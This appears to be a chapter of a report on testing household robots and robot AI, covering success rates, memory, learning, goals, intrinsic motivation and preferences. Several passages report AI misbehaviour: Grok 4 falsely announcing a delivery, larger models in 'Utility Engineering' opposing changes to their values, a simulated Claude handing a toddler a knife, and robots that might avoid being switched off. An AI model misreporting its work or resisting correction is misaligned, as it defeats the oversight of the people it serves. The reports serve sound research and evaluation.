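Ninety-nine per cent is also less impressive than it sounds if it refers to single actions. The dishwasher job in Figure's Helix 02 video took 61 actions. If each succeeded 99% of the time, independently, and no mistake could be put right, the chance of finishing would be

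0.99<sup>61</sup> ≈ 0.54

or little better than a coin toss. To finish nine times in ten, the robot would need about 99.8% per action.

Recovering from mistakes greatly raises the completion rate. A robot that notices and repairs half its mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.5% per action and finishes the task 74% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 94% of the time. After a failed grasp, Helix 2.5 can step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed, and this may raise its score as much as a better grip would. Failures are also probably not independent. A greasy hand spoils many actions in a row, which concentrates the failures in a few runs and leaves more runs with none.

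If the results are independent, the chance of completing several chores is also the product of the success rates for each. At Figure's rates, a robot asked to fold the towels, tidy the toys and make the bed would complete all three about one time in six.

### What a tester should write down

The tester should set the rules for success and the time limit before the first trial, and count every trial, including those that went wrong because of a flat battery or a bad start. Each failure needs a short description, because a towel left on the sofa and a broken lamp lower the success rate equally, but only the broken lamp should stop a parent from buying the robot.

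Speed is the time from the request to the finished job, and testers should time failed attempts too. They should count interventions separately from other failures, because a robot that stops and leaves a towel unfolded is safer than one that a person has to grab. They should also note small favours, such as handing over a basket.

The record should also state whether the home, the objects, the task, or some combination of these was new to the robot. The maker has to supply part of this information, since only the maker knows what the robot was trained on. Where possible, the tester should repeat the trials in a familiar place to show whether failures come from poor transfer or poor skill.

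The record of a modest test might read: "The robot tried to load the dishwasher 20 times across four homes. It finished 13 times, failed to finish 4 times, and was stopped by a person 3 times. The median time was 9 minutes. The robot had been trained on the task, but the homes and dishes were new to it. It broke one plate." The success rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 82%, which doesn't account for similarities between trials in the same home.

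## Testing memory, learning and response to surprises

When engineers train a robot to load the dishwasher and it succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts, the score mostly measures how well the training went, and so would a perfect score. The robot would score the same even if it could learn nothing else. An owner learns more about its general ability when she wants something done her own way, when a drawer jams, or when the person expecting a cup of tea has gone upstairs. A generally capable robot would learn a new task from one demonstration, remember people and places for weeks, notice and recover from its own failures, and ask when it needed to.

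### Why the weights stay fixed

Once a robot is in service, its policy usually stops changing. Wang and Sun note that most machine learning systems are static checkpoints, saved copies of a network that learn nothing after training. Such a robot could wash up in the same kitchen a thousand times without any change to its weights (the network's parameters).

One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. Many skills share the same weights, so a change that helps one can spoil another. Take a toy policy with only two weights, *a* and *b*, that decides how hard to grip an object:

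force = *a* × heaviness + *b* × slipperiness

The weights for heaviness (*a*) and slipperiness (*b*) both start at 2. A glass scores 1 for each, so the robot grips it with a force of 4, which is right. A wet pan scores 2 for heaviness and 1 for slipperiness, so it gets a force of 6, but it needs 11. The smallest change to the weights that fixes this raises *a* to 4 and *b* to 3. Training on the pan alone also raises the force on the glass to 7, which breaks it.

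Setting *a* to 7 and *b* to −3 would work for both the glass and the pan, and training on the two together would find those values. Engineers can limit forgetting in this way, by mixing old examples with new ones. But this requires keeping the old data and repeating much of the training, which is hard to do inside a robot in somebody's kitchen.

Makers also have a commercial reason to freeze the weights. If a company tests one version of a policy in 30 homes, the results apply to every robot that runs that version. If each robot then changed its own weights in use, it would be running a version nobody had tested.

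### Learning from its own attempts

Robots can still learn from experience if engineers collect it and retrain the model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence did this with RECAP, a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning from the results of one's own actions. The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the *value function*, then learns to predict how many steps remain before the task succeeds.

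These predictions make it possible to judge single moments within a long attempt. Each step costs one point, so a robot with 100 steps to go is in a state with a value of −100. The *advantage* of a stretch of movement is

*A* = *r* + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

where *r* is the points scored during the stretch and *V* is the value. Suppose a robot making espresso is at −100, and ten steps later it is at −80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so it has got ten steps further than expected. If it had fumbled the coffee holder and fallen to −130, the advantage would have been −40.

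RECAP labels a movement "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task or if it is a human correction, and "negative" otherwise. As with the quality scores in π0.7, the policy trains on all the movements and their labels, and at run time the engineers request only positive movements.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on making espresso and handling laundry and cardboard boxes. Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of espressos and button-up shirts it finished per hour, and roughly halved the failures. The robot succeeded about 90% of the time or more on everything except the shirts, and once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

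The improvement took a lot of practice. One policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each raised its success rate to 97%. At the limit of 200 seconds per attempt, this could have taken up to 67 hours, whereas a person would have needed to be told only once. With the boxes, hourly output fell after a first round of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and doubled only after the second round.

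In RECAP, people chose what the robot practised, marked its results and reset the scene. The robot was retrained between rounds, each time starting from the original pretrained model to keep the policy from drifting. RECAP is therefore good evidence that a company can make its robots better at a job, but it does not show that a robot can improve on its own in a customer's home. The robot also explored very little, relying on chance variation and human corrections to find better methods. Later work such as *ExToken* (2026) is meant to make exploration more structured.

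### Learning from one showing

A single example is usually too little to retrain a large network. The alternative is *in-context learning*, which puts the demonstration in the model's input along with the request and leaves the weights unchanged. Language models have long learned tasks from written examples this way.

Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues filmed a person doing a new task and gave the recording to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model without special robot training. Astra then did the task with a robot arm on the first try, but this is only one success in one video.

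In two simpler tasks described in the same article, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, adds that the model often pauses for seconds to work out its next movement. Astra might therefore understand a demonstration of how to fold a fitted sheet but still be unable to fold one.

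Results also depend on how the model is connected to the robot, so a poor score may reflect the connection more than the model. Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models several kinds of control, from setting the torque of each motor to giving high-level directions to a pretrained controller. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, written for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) compared two arrangements. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easy test when it chose among ready-made movements using text descriptions, but in 90% at a harder test when it worked from camera images and directed the movements itself. The second arrangement cost about $5 per attempt.

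Language models can also learn by writing things down. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. The scores combine what the models learned from practising with what they could already do.

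Notes avoid catastrophic forgetting, because adding a line about pans doesn't change the line about glasses. An owner can also read them and delete the wrong ones. They work better for facts and procedures than for touch, since a note can't teach how a jar lid feels just before it loosens. Code can hold somewhat more. According to the newsletter *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*, Nvidia's ASPIRE agent writes and refines its own control programs and saves them in a library of skills it can reuse on different robots.

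### Remembering for minutes and for weeks

Many robot policies act only on what the cameras show at that moment. If somebody hides a toy in one of four closed drawers, such a policy has to guess and finds it a quarter of the time. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a Physical Intelligence model two kinds of memory. Video frames from up to the last 54 seconds preserve details such as where the gripper slipped. A running text summary covers the rest of the task, for example that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet and picked up a bowl.

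The model also learns what to leave out, so that three bowls of different colours become "three bowls". Torne and colleagues found that a version with a list of all its past instructions did much worse. Human demonstrators rarely fail at the same step several times in a row, so a list that repeated "pick up bowl" three times looked unlike anything in the training data.

They tested the system on gathering the items for a recipe in unfamiliar kitchens and on cleaning up a kitchen, with ten attempts per recipe or task. These jobs required up to 15 minutes of memory, and the robot did worse if it lost either kind of memory. Without the video, it could lose track of how long it had been wiping a surface and keep wiping indefinitely. Without the summary, it had trouble keeping track of the recipe and remembering to close doors.

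Fifteen minutes of memory was also enough for the robot to make a grilled cheese sandwich, but it is too short for getting to know a family. Torne and colleagues leave memory that lasts for weeks or months to future work. The robot-memory benchmarks listed in *Mem4Act* (2026) also seem to test mainly what a robot must remember during a task. One of them, RoboMME, has 16 tasks that cover time, place, objects and procedures.

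A robot has to judge what is worth saving, recall it at the right moment and discard it when it is out of date. This is harder than storing the information, since a name or a floor plan takes up little disk space. If a robot greets its owner by name after a month, it has shown only that it saved a name and can match it to a face. It would be more impressive if it looked for the scissors where she had moved them last week.

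### Noticing a failure and trying something else

A robot has to detect a failure before it can recover from it. A value function can help because its estimate drops when something goes wrong, as it did at the mistakes in Amin and colleagues' recordings. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a written record of finished stages and should move on only when the camera images indicate that the current stage is complete. This reduced the number of skipped steps in simulation and on a real robot.

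After a failed attempt, the robot must try something different. Torne and colleagues tested this by having a robot pick up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height and open fridges with no visible sign of which way the door opened. The policy without memory kept repeating the same failed movement because it had no record of what it had tried. The policy with memory adjusted the height of its grasp or tried opening the door the other way.

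Operators had demonstrated these corrections beforehand, and the training examples included the failed attempts before each correction. So the robot had learned when to switch to an alternative that people had shown it. Inventing an alternative, such as lifting a jammed drawer while pulling it, is harder. A tester should ask the maker which recoveries the robot has practised and then choose a different problem.

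### Errands without hands

A robot can fail at an errand because it planned badly or because its hands couldn't carry out the plan. Language models have served as planners since at least 2022, when Google's SayCan used one to break a request into small steps. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots for this kind of planning, and that Elon Musk has said his company's Grok model will be the orchestrator for Optimus.

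Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested planning separately by using a robot with no hands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models steer a small wheeled robot, built on a base from the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, through the stages of delivering butter. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map, wait and send messages. Each model attempted every task five times. Three people steered the robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

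| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in legs of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
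| Do the whole errand within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Three other models did worse. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had adapted for reasoning about the physical world, scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 scored 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. With so few trials, small differences between models could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 25% to 58%. The difference between the models and the people is much too large for chance to explain.

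Some failures were social, as when Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Others were spatial, as when Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better view of the bags until it was lost. Sharrock and colleagues judged that its 60% score for route planning was mostly luck, because the models aimed straight at the destination through walls and sometimes drifted round the corner by accident.

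The missing user and the unconfirmed delivery both test whether a robot knows when to ask. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

If a robot is 90% sure where a cup belongs, and its owner would need 30 seconds to fix a mistake, asking her saves three seconds on average, and she would probably take longer than that to answer. If it is 90% sure which pills are her father's, it should still ask, because a mistake could harm him. A robot that asked about everything would do well on a test that counted only the times it failed to ask when it should have, so a tester should count needless questions too.

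These scores date from October 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. Andon Labs does not appear to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models held the top two places on its robot-control index in November, ahead of every model designed for robots. But that index measures control, so it doesn't test whether the newer models would notice that somebody had left the room.

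The simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' test had the opposite weakness. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect at playing melodies on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus, where the robot has to work out an answer and then press or slide something. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Putting a dish in a rack takes little reasoning, so the models presumably struggled to control the hands.

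A robot can also reason well but act badly because it misunderstands its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then as controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so homes should not expect the same rate. Still, asking a robot how it would act is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

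### A test from Monday to Friday

A household can test these abilities together in a week. On Sunday, the tester watches where the robot puts the mugs and has it fold ten towels as a baseline.

On Monday, the owner tells the robot that blue mugs go on the low shelf by the window, because her father cannot reach the cupboard. She shows it once with one mug. The robot then puts away a different blue mug and a white one. If it puts both on the low shelf, it has learned a rule about all mugs instead of only blue ones.

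On Tuesday, the tester puts a box in front of the shelf, blocking the robot's usual reach. The robot does well if it moves the box, reaches round it or asks for help. If it keeps pushing the mug against the box, it has not noticed the failure or has no other method. If it puts the mug in the old cupboard without telling anyone, it has missed the purpose of the task, since the father still can't reach his mug. If the robot gets stuck, the owner shows it once how to slide the box aside.

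The tester restarts the robot on Thursday night to clear anything held only in temporary memory. On Friday, the box is back in front of the shelf, and another family member asks the robot to empty the dishwasher, which contains a new blue mug. Nobody mentions the rule. The robot should take the mug to the shelf and slide the box aside straight away. It then folds ten more towels, enough to reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one.

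A robot can pass by guessing more easily than it seems. If the kitchen has four places for mugs, a robot that guesses separately for each of five mugs has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right, but a robot that picks one place and puts every mug there has one chance in four. Testing three unrelated rules, each with four possible answers, reduces that to one in 64, so adding rules guards against guessing better than adding mugs.

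The robot's mistakes are informative too. If it can recite the rule on Friday but puts the mug in the cupboard, it stored the rule but didn't use it. If it goes to the right shelf but pushes against the box again, it remembered what the owner told it but not what it learned from Tuesday's failure. If it puts the mug in the right place but does much worse with the towels, the maker may have retrained the model and made it forget some of what it had learned. The tester therefore needs the maker's record of the week's software updates and remote connections, which would also show whether an employee could have entered the rule by hand.

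On the published evidence, a 2026 robot with a good language model as its planner has a reasonable chance of passing Monday's test, if it can handle mugs. Its result on Tuesday depends on whether anyone has trained it to deal with obstacles. Friday's result is the least certain, because published tests of memory in robot policies last only minutes. If the robot passes, the owner can tell it that her father has gone home and the blue mugs belong in the cupboard again, then check where it puts them on Saturday.

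## Judging whether a robot has goals of its own

A robot has a goal of its own if it chose the aim, or can revise it, and pursues it without a current instruction. A robot that still puts the father's mug on the low shelf a week after being told to has remembered someone else's rule. Many robots meet part of the definition, which makes them easy to misjudge.

### Five kinds of goal

In the simplest case, a robot follows an instruction. A robot running π0.7 puts a cup in the sink because somebody asked it to, and has no further task once the cup is there.

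A robot may also derive subgoals that nobody stated, as π0.5 does when it turns "clean the bedroom" into "pick up the pillow". Picking up the pillow serves only the original request.

A standing aim is one that a robot keeps between requests. UBTECH's Walker S2, for example, has a standing aim to keep its battery charged. Its engineers presumably gave it this aim, and nothing suggests that the robot can drop it.

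Some robots generate new goals that are not steps in a task a person assigned. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner described an experiment with a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat. The dog chose what to do with the objects around it according to what it was getting better at predicting. The researchers had programmed this rule for choosing activities.

Finally, a robot might revise its highest aims, which its other goals serve. People do this when they give up a career to care for a parent. A robot built to seek novelty would do it if it began to put the household's elderly dog ahead of novelty. No robot is known to have done this. Commercial robots in 2026 follow instructions, derive subgoals and keep standing aims, while robots that generate goals are still research projects.

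### Curiosity and self-set practice

Engineers can make a robot choose its own activities by rewarding something other than a finished task. *Intrinsic motivation* means doing something for its own sake. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one who finds it interesting and one who wants a good grade. In a machine, the motive has to be a number the machine can compute from its own experience.

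Oudeyer and Kaplan classified such numbers in 2007. As *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises their scheme, some rewards depend on what the robot knows about its surroundings and others on its competence. One reward based on knowledge is *learning progress*, the recent fall in the robot's prediction error:

*r*<sub>t</sub> = *E*<sub>t−w</sub> − *E*<sub>t</sub>

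Here *E*<sub>t</sub> is the robot's average error in an activity at time *t*, and *w* is the period over which it measures improvement.

Suppose engineers reward a robot for reducing its prediction error, and it can stare at a wall, watch static on a television or squeeze a sponge. Over ten minutes, its error stays at 1 for the wall and 50 for the static, but falls from 30 to 22 for the sponge. The rewards are 0, 0 and 8, so it keeps squeezing. An hour later, its error for the sponge falls only from 5 to 4, for a reward of 1. The robot moves on to a jar lid, where its error is falling from 40 to 35, for a reward of 5. If engineers rewarded the error itself, the robot would keep watching the static, where its error stays at 50.

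A robot guided by learning progress can move between activities without having a goal that it could reach or miss. *Autotelic* agents have such goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, defines them as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes their parts: a way to select a goal for each practice session, a policy that pursues whatever goal it receives, and a reward function for that goal. The robot might select "sponge in the mug", try it, check the mug, learn from the result and select another goal.

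Language models let a robot express such goals in words. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, had one propose practice tasks for a simulated robot. A team of AI agents then wrote a program for each task, checked the result and saved the code that worked. The system chose tasks that were new but learnable. For a task with one object and one skill, the score is

score = 1/√(*n* + 1) × 4*r*(1 − *r*)

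where *n* is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object, and *r* is a cautious estimate of the skill's success rate. If the robot has tried to lift a bowl eight times and its lifting skill works half the time, lifting the bowl scores 1/3 × 1 = 0.33. Opening a drawer that it has never touched, with a skill that works one time in ten, scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36, so it practises on the drawer.

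Fifty rounds of this play raised success on new simulated tasks from 23.2% to 32.3%. Fifty rounds of randomly chosen tasks raised it only to 24.7%, so the choice of goals mattered as well as the practice. The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. With skills from simulated play, a real arm succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts, compared with 24 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before testing, Zhang and colleagues switched off the part that proposes goals, so the system set its own goals only during practice and then did what people asked.

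*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) proposes that the main function of such motives is to help an agent build a model of its world, so that it can adapt to new tasks with little or no practice.

### Robots that protect their own condition

A curious robot with no goal of self-preservation might explore until its battery ran out. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal through *homeostasis*, which keeps the body's condition within the limits that life requires. Man and Damasio propose a new class of robots that would do something similar, using advances in soft materials, but they do not report building one. According to Science News' *A will to survive might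 take AI to the next level*, they expect that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide it.

Researchers have turned the homeostatic part into mathematics. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory in which an agent's *drive* is the distance between its present condition and its ideal one. With two needs, a simple version is

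*d* = √((*h*₁\* − *h*₁)² + (*h*₂\* − *h*₂)²)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the current values and the asterisks mark the ideal ones. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

If each percentage point and each degree counts as one unit, a robot whose battery is 40 percentage points too low and whose motors are 30 degrees too hot has a drive of √(40² + 30²) = 50. Charging fully would lower the drive to 30, for a reward of 20, while cooling down completely would lower it to 40, for a reward of 10. The robot therefore charges first. If its motors had been cool, the same charge would have given a reward of 40, because in this theory one need reduces the value of satisfying another.

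Such an agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation, an artificial animal heard a bell before each cold spell and learned to shiver at the sound. Yoshida and colleagues cite work from 2024 as evidence that the method can run in real-world systems. A robot of this kind works out for itself how to stay charged, but staying charged is a standing aim that it cannot decide to drop.

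*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) points out that rewards based on a machine's internal condition affect its behaviour even when there is nothing new to explore. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, designers of social robots have given such internal needs much attention.

### Language models without a task

An AI agent can also invent activities without a programmed reward for curiosity. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents simulated bodies on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran for 30 hours on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

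The agents climbed, built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. One drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another announced a record of 50 juggling cycles, then worked out that the cubes had never flown, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The agents also learned from playing. When Cloos and colleagues later asked them to put objects on the island's highest point, the agents placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for newcomers.

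The agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, which comes close to an instruction to explore. Five other agents ran without the file and with a shorter prompt, and their range of activities was not clearly different. The choice of model mattered more, as agents running GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did much less even with the file. The inclination to play therefore seems to come largely from a model's training. The file also included an instruction not to change it, so the main experiment could not show whether the agents would revise their highest aims.

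The agents were not entirely left alone either, because a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Some replied with a single full stop and did nothing. A language model computes nothing until a program runs it, so a robot built around one will be idle unless its makers have decided it should keep going.

In an earlier experiment, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models without bodies that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran each model three times. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started a project every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. Szeider thinks these habits probably reflect the models' training data and design, not self-awareness.

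### Preferences in language models

Since language models increasingly plan what robots do, their preferences could influence a robot whenever a request leaves room for choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, using

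*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.2 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first with probability Φ(0.7), or about 76%.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea, in under 1% of the sets of three options tested. When these models could answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models' choices also showed more opposition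 to having their values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues did not find that the models actively resisted such changes.

These preferences are mostly answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences motivate a model to work. Seven models again had coherent preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The researchers told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

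The promise made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). When the models were directly urged to make an effort, judges preferred their work in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were capable of better work. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so what was promised could affect it.

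A defender of *Utility Engineering* can reply that people's preferences don't always affect their effort either. A conscientious translator works equally hard for a charity she likes and one she doesn't. Preferences may still guide choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences predicted its advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on its task performance. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. A robot's choices are therefore better evidence of its preferences than what it says it likes.

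A model's estimate of its owner's preferences is separate from any goals of its own. If it estimates that she would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such judgments. A robot that chooses badly on its owner's behalf may therefore have misjudged what she wants rather than pursued a goal of its own.

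### What makes a goal the robot's own

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. He called the third approach the *intentional stance*. Dennett held that if this approach predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have goals, and there is no further inner fact to look for. He counted even a thermostat as a very simple case.

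We can predict that Walker S2 will go to the battery station by saying that it wants to stay charged, or just by saying that it goes there when its charge is low. The first description would add something to the second if the robot looked for another station when the first one was blocked. On this view, having goals is a matter of degree, and a tester can measure that degree.

Critics consider this too generous. For Man and Damasio, a machine needs something at stake before it can care about what it does. A robot with a flat battery works as well as before once somebody recharges it, whereas an animal that starves to death cannot be revived. Their condition identifies a real difference between robots and animals, but it is hard to use as a test. The drive equation above takes a few lines of code, and few people would say those lines feel anything. If feeling is also required, no test of behaviour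 can establish whether a robot has goals of its own. Feeling may well matter more than prediction when people decide how they should treat a robot.

Others object that a goal is an agent's own only if it originates with the agent, so a trained robot can have no goals of its own. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes intrinsic motivation as an engineered reward, so even a robot's curiosity would not count. The usual reply is that human goals have outside causes too. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature defines no reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced their preferences.

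The objection holds only if training differs from a human past in some relevant way. Parents intend their children to be honest, and an honest adult's honesty is still her own, so it is not enough that makers intend a robot's goals while evolution intends nothing. Continuing control is a better candidate. A company can overwrite a robot's aims overnight without giving it a reason, which parents cannot do to an adult. This suggests that whether an aim is the robot's own depends less on where it came from than on whether the robot can weigh it, and keep it or give it up in the light of experience. The reply therefore refutes the claim that trained goals can *never* be a robot's own, but it does not show that any existing robot has such goals. Walker S2's battery aim still belongs to its engineers.

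### Four tests

The woman's rented robot said it would like to water the plants because it enjoys being by the window. Once she has ruled out a remote operator, she can test whether the remark reflects a goal of the robot's own.

| Test | What she does | What a scripted robot would do | What a robot with its own aim would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | Puts a chair in front of the window | Push against the chair, stop or report an error | Move the chair or find another way round |
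| Remove the instruction | Deletes the watering routine and the text describing the robot's character | Stop going to the window, or carry on exactly as before if the script is stored elsewhere | Keep going there, at times that suit the circumstances |
| Offer a trade-off | Makes time at the window cost extra work or battery charge | Ignore the price | Accept low prices and refuse high ones, fairly consistently |
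| Leave it unoccupied | Makes no requests for a day | Stand still or repeat an idle routine | Start activities, vary them and return to some |

Blocking the route shows whether the robot is pursuing an outcome, but a robot ordered to water the plants would also move the chair. Carrying the plants into a dark hallway reveals more. If the robot goes to the plants, it was concerned with watering them. If it still goes to the empty window, it has some other reason to be there. If it does neither, the remark was probably only conversation.

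The instruction is hard to remove because it may be in a schedule, a hidden prompt or the robot's notes, and the owner will need the maker's help to find every place it is stored. If the behaviour continues once the instruction is gone, it probably comes from training, as the play on the island seems to have done. The behaviour could then reflect the robot's own aim, provided that the robot can also give that aim up.

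For the trade-off, she could let the robot spend half an hour at the window in exchange for 5, 20 or 60 percentage points of charge, and repeat each offer on different days in different words. The robot has to lose the charge, because a model's stated preferences are weak evidence. If the robot has an aim, the most charge it will give up should stay about the same across days and wordings. Engineers can program such a limit, and the charging robot described earlier would have one, so this test shows how strong an aim is but not whether it is the robot's own.

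The best way to test whether a robot generates its own goals is to give it no requests for a day. It must be switched on and free to move, in a room without hot pans or anything fragile. Small movements such as looking around or stretching may be stored animations, which will repeat in the same form. A robot running a random program would vary its behaviour, but it would not resume yesterday's half-built tower or cancel a record that broke rules it had set itself. The owner should also ask whether a program keeps prompting the robot to do something, and how the prompts are worded.

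None of these tests would show that a robot can revise its highest aims. Showing this would require months of records, including the reasons for each change and proof that no software update caused it.

### Why makers avoid independent aims

Makers probably have commercial reasons not to build robots with goals of their own. People buy a household robot to do chores such as washing the dishes, and they gain nothing if it prefers to do something else. A maker can promise a success rate only if the robot attempts the job. Such goals would also make it harder to say who is responsible when something breaks.

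Safety is another reason. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken human oversight, and that a factory robot should not improvise. Researchers call this conflict the autonomy-alignment problem, as in the title of *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024). The methods in this section could create this conflict in a home. A robot rewarded for learning progress might drop cups because it learns something from how each one breaks. One that protected its own condition might leave a job unfinished to save its battery, or avoid being switched off. Makers can get much of the benefit at less risk by letting a robot set its own goals in simulation and turning that ability off before delivery, as Zhang and colleagues did before their tests.

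Among the usual standards for AGI, only Harnad's Total Turing Test requires independent aims. Man and Damasio would also require a machine to have a stake in its own survival, which they think it needs to cope with an unpredictable world. Software has achieved a lot in mathematics and programming without such a stake, which is evidence against requiring one for intelligence in general, but weaker evidence against requiring one for a machine that has to keep a body working.

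Embodied AGI probably needs some of the abilities that go with having goals. A robot that looked after a house for months would have to notice a leak nobody had mentioned, and it would learn faster if it could decide what to practise. But these abilities could all serve an aim its owner had set, so the robot would not need aims of its own.

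## Judging whether a robot has a personality

A robot with no goals of its own could still have a personality, because people can do the same job in different ways. For example, one nurse may be brisk and another chatty, though both give patients the right medication. To count as personality, a way of behaving has to recur, carry over across different kinds of situations, and distinguish one individual from another. A robot that greets everybody with the same joke meets only the first condition.

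Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, turned this definition into measurements. They analysed 27,803 records of AI agents at work on 12 kinds of task, including research and programming. The agents ran on 80 language models. The researchers measured 318 features of their conduct, such as how often they stated a plan, and subtracted the average effect of each task. A feature counted as a trait if it was stable across a model's records, ranked the models similarly in different tasks, and differed enough between models. For the last test, they calculated the share of the variation that lies between models:

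share = σ²<sub>between</sub> / (σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>within</sub>)

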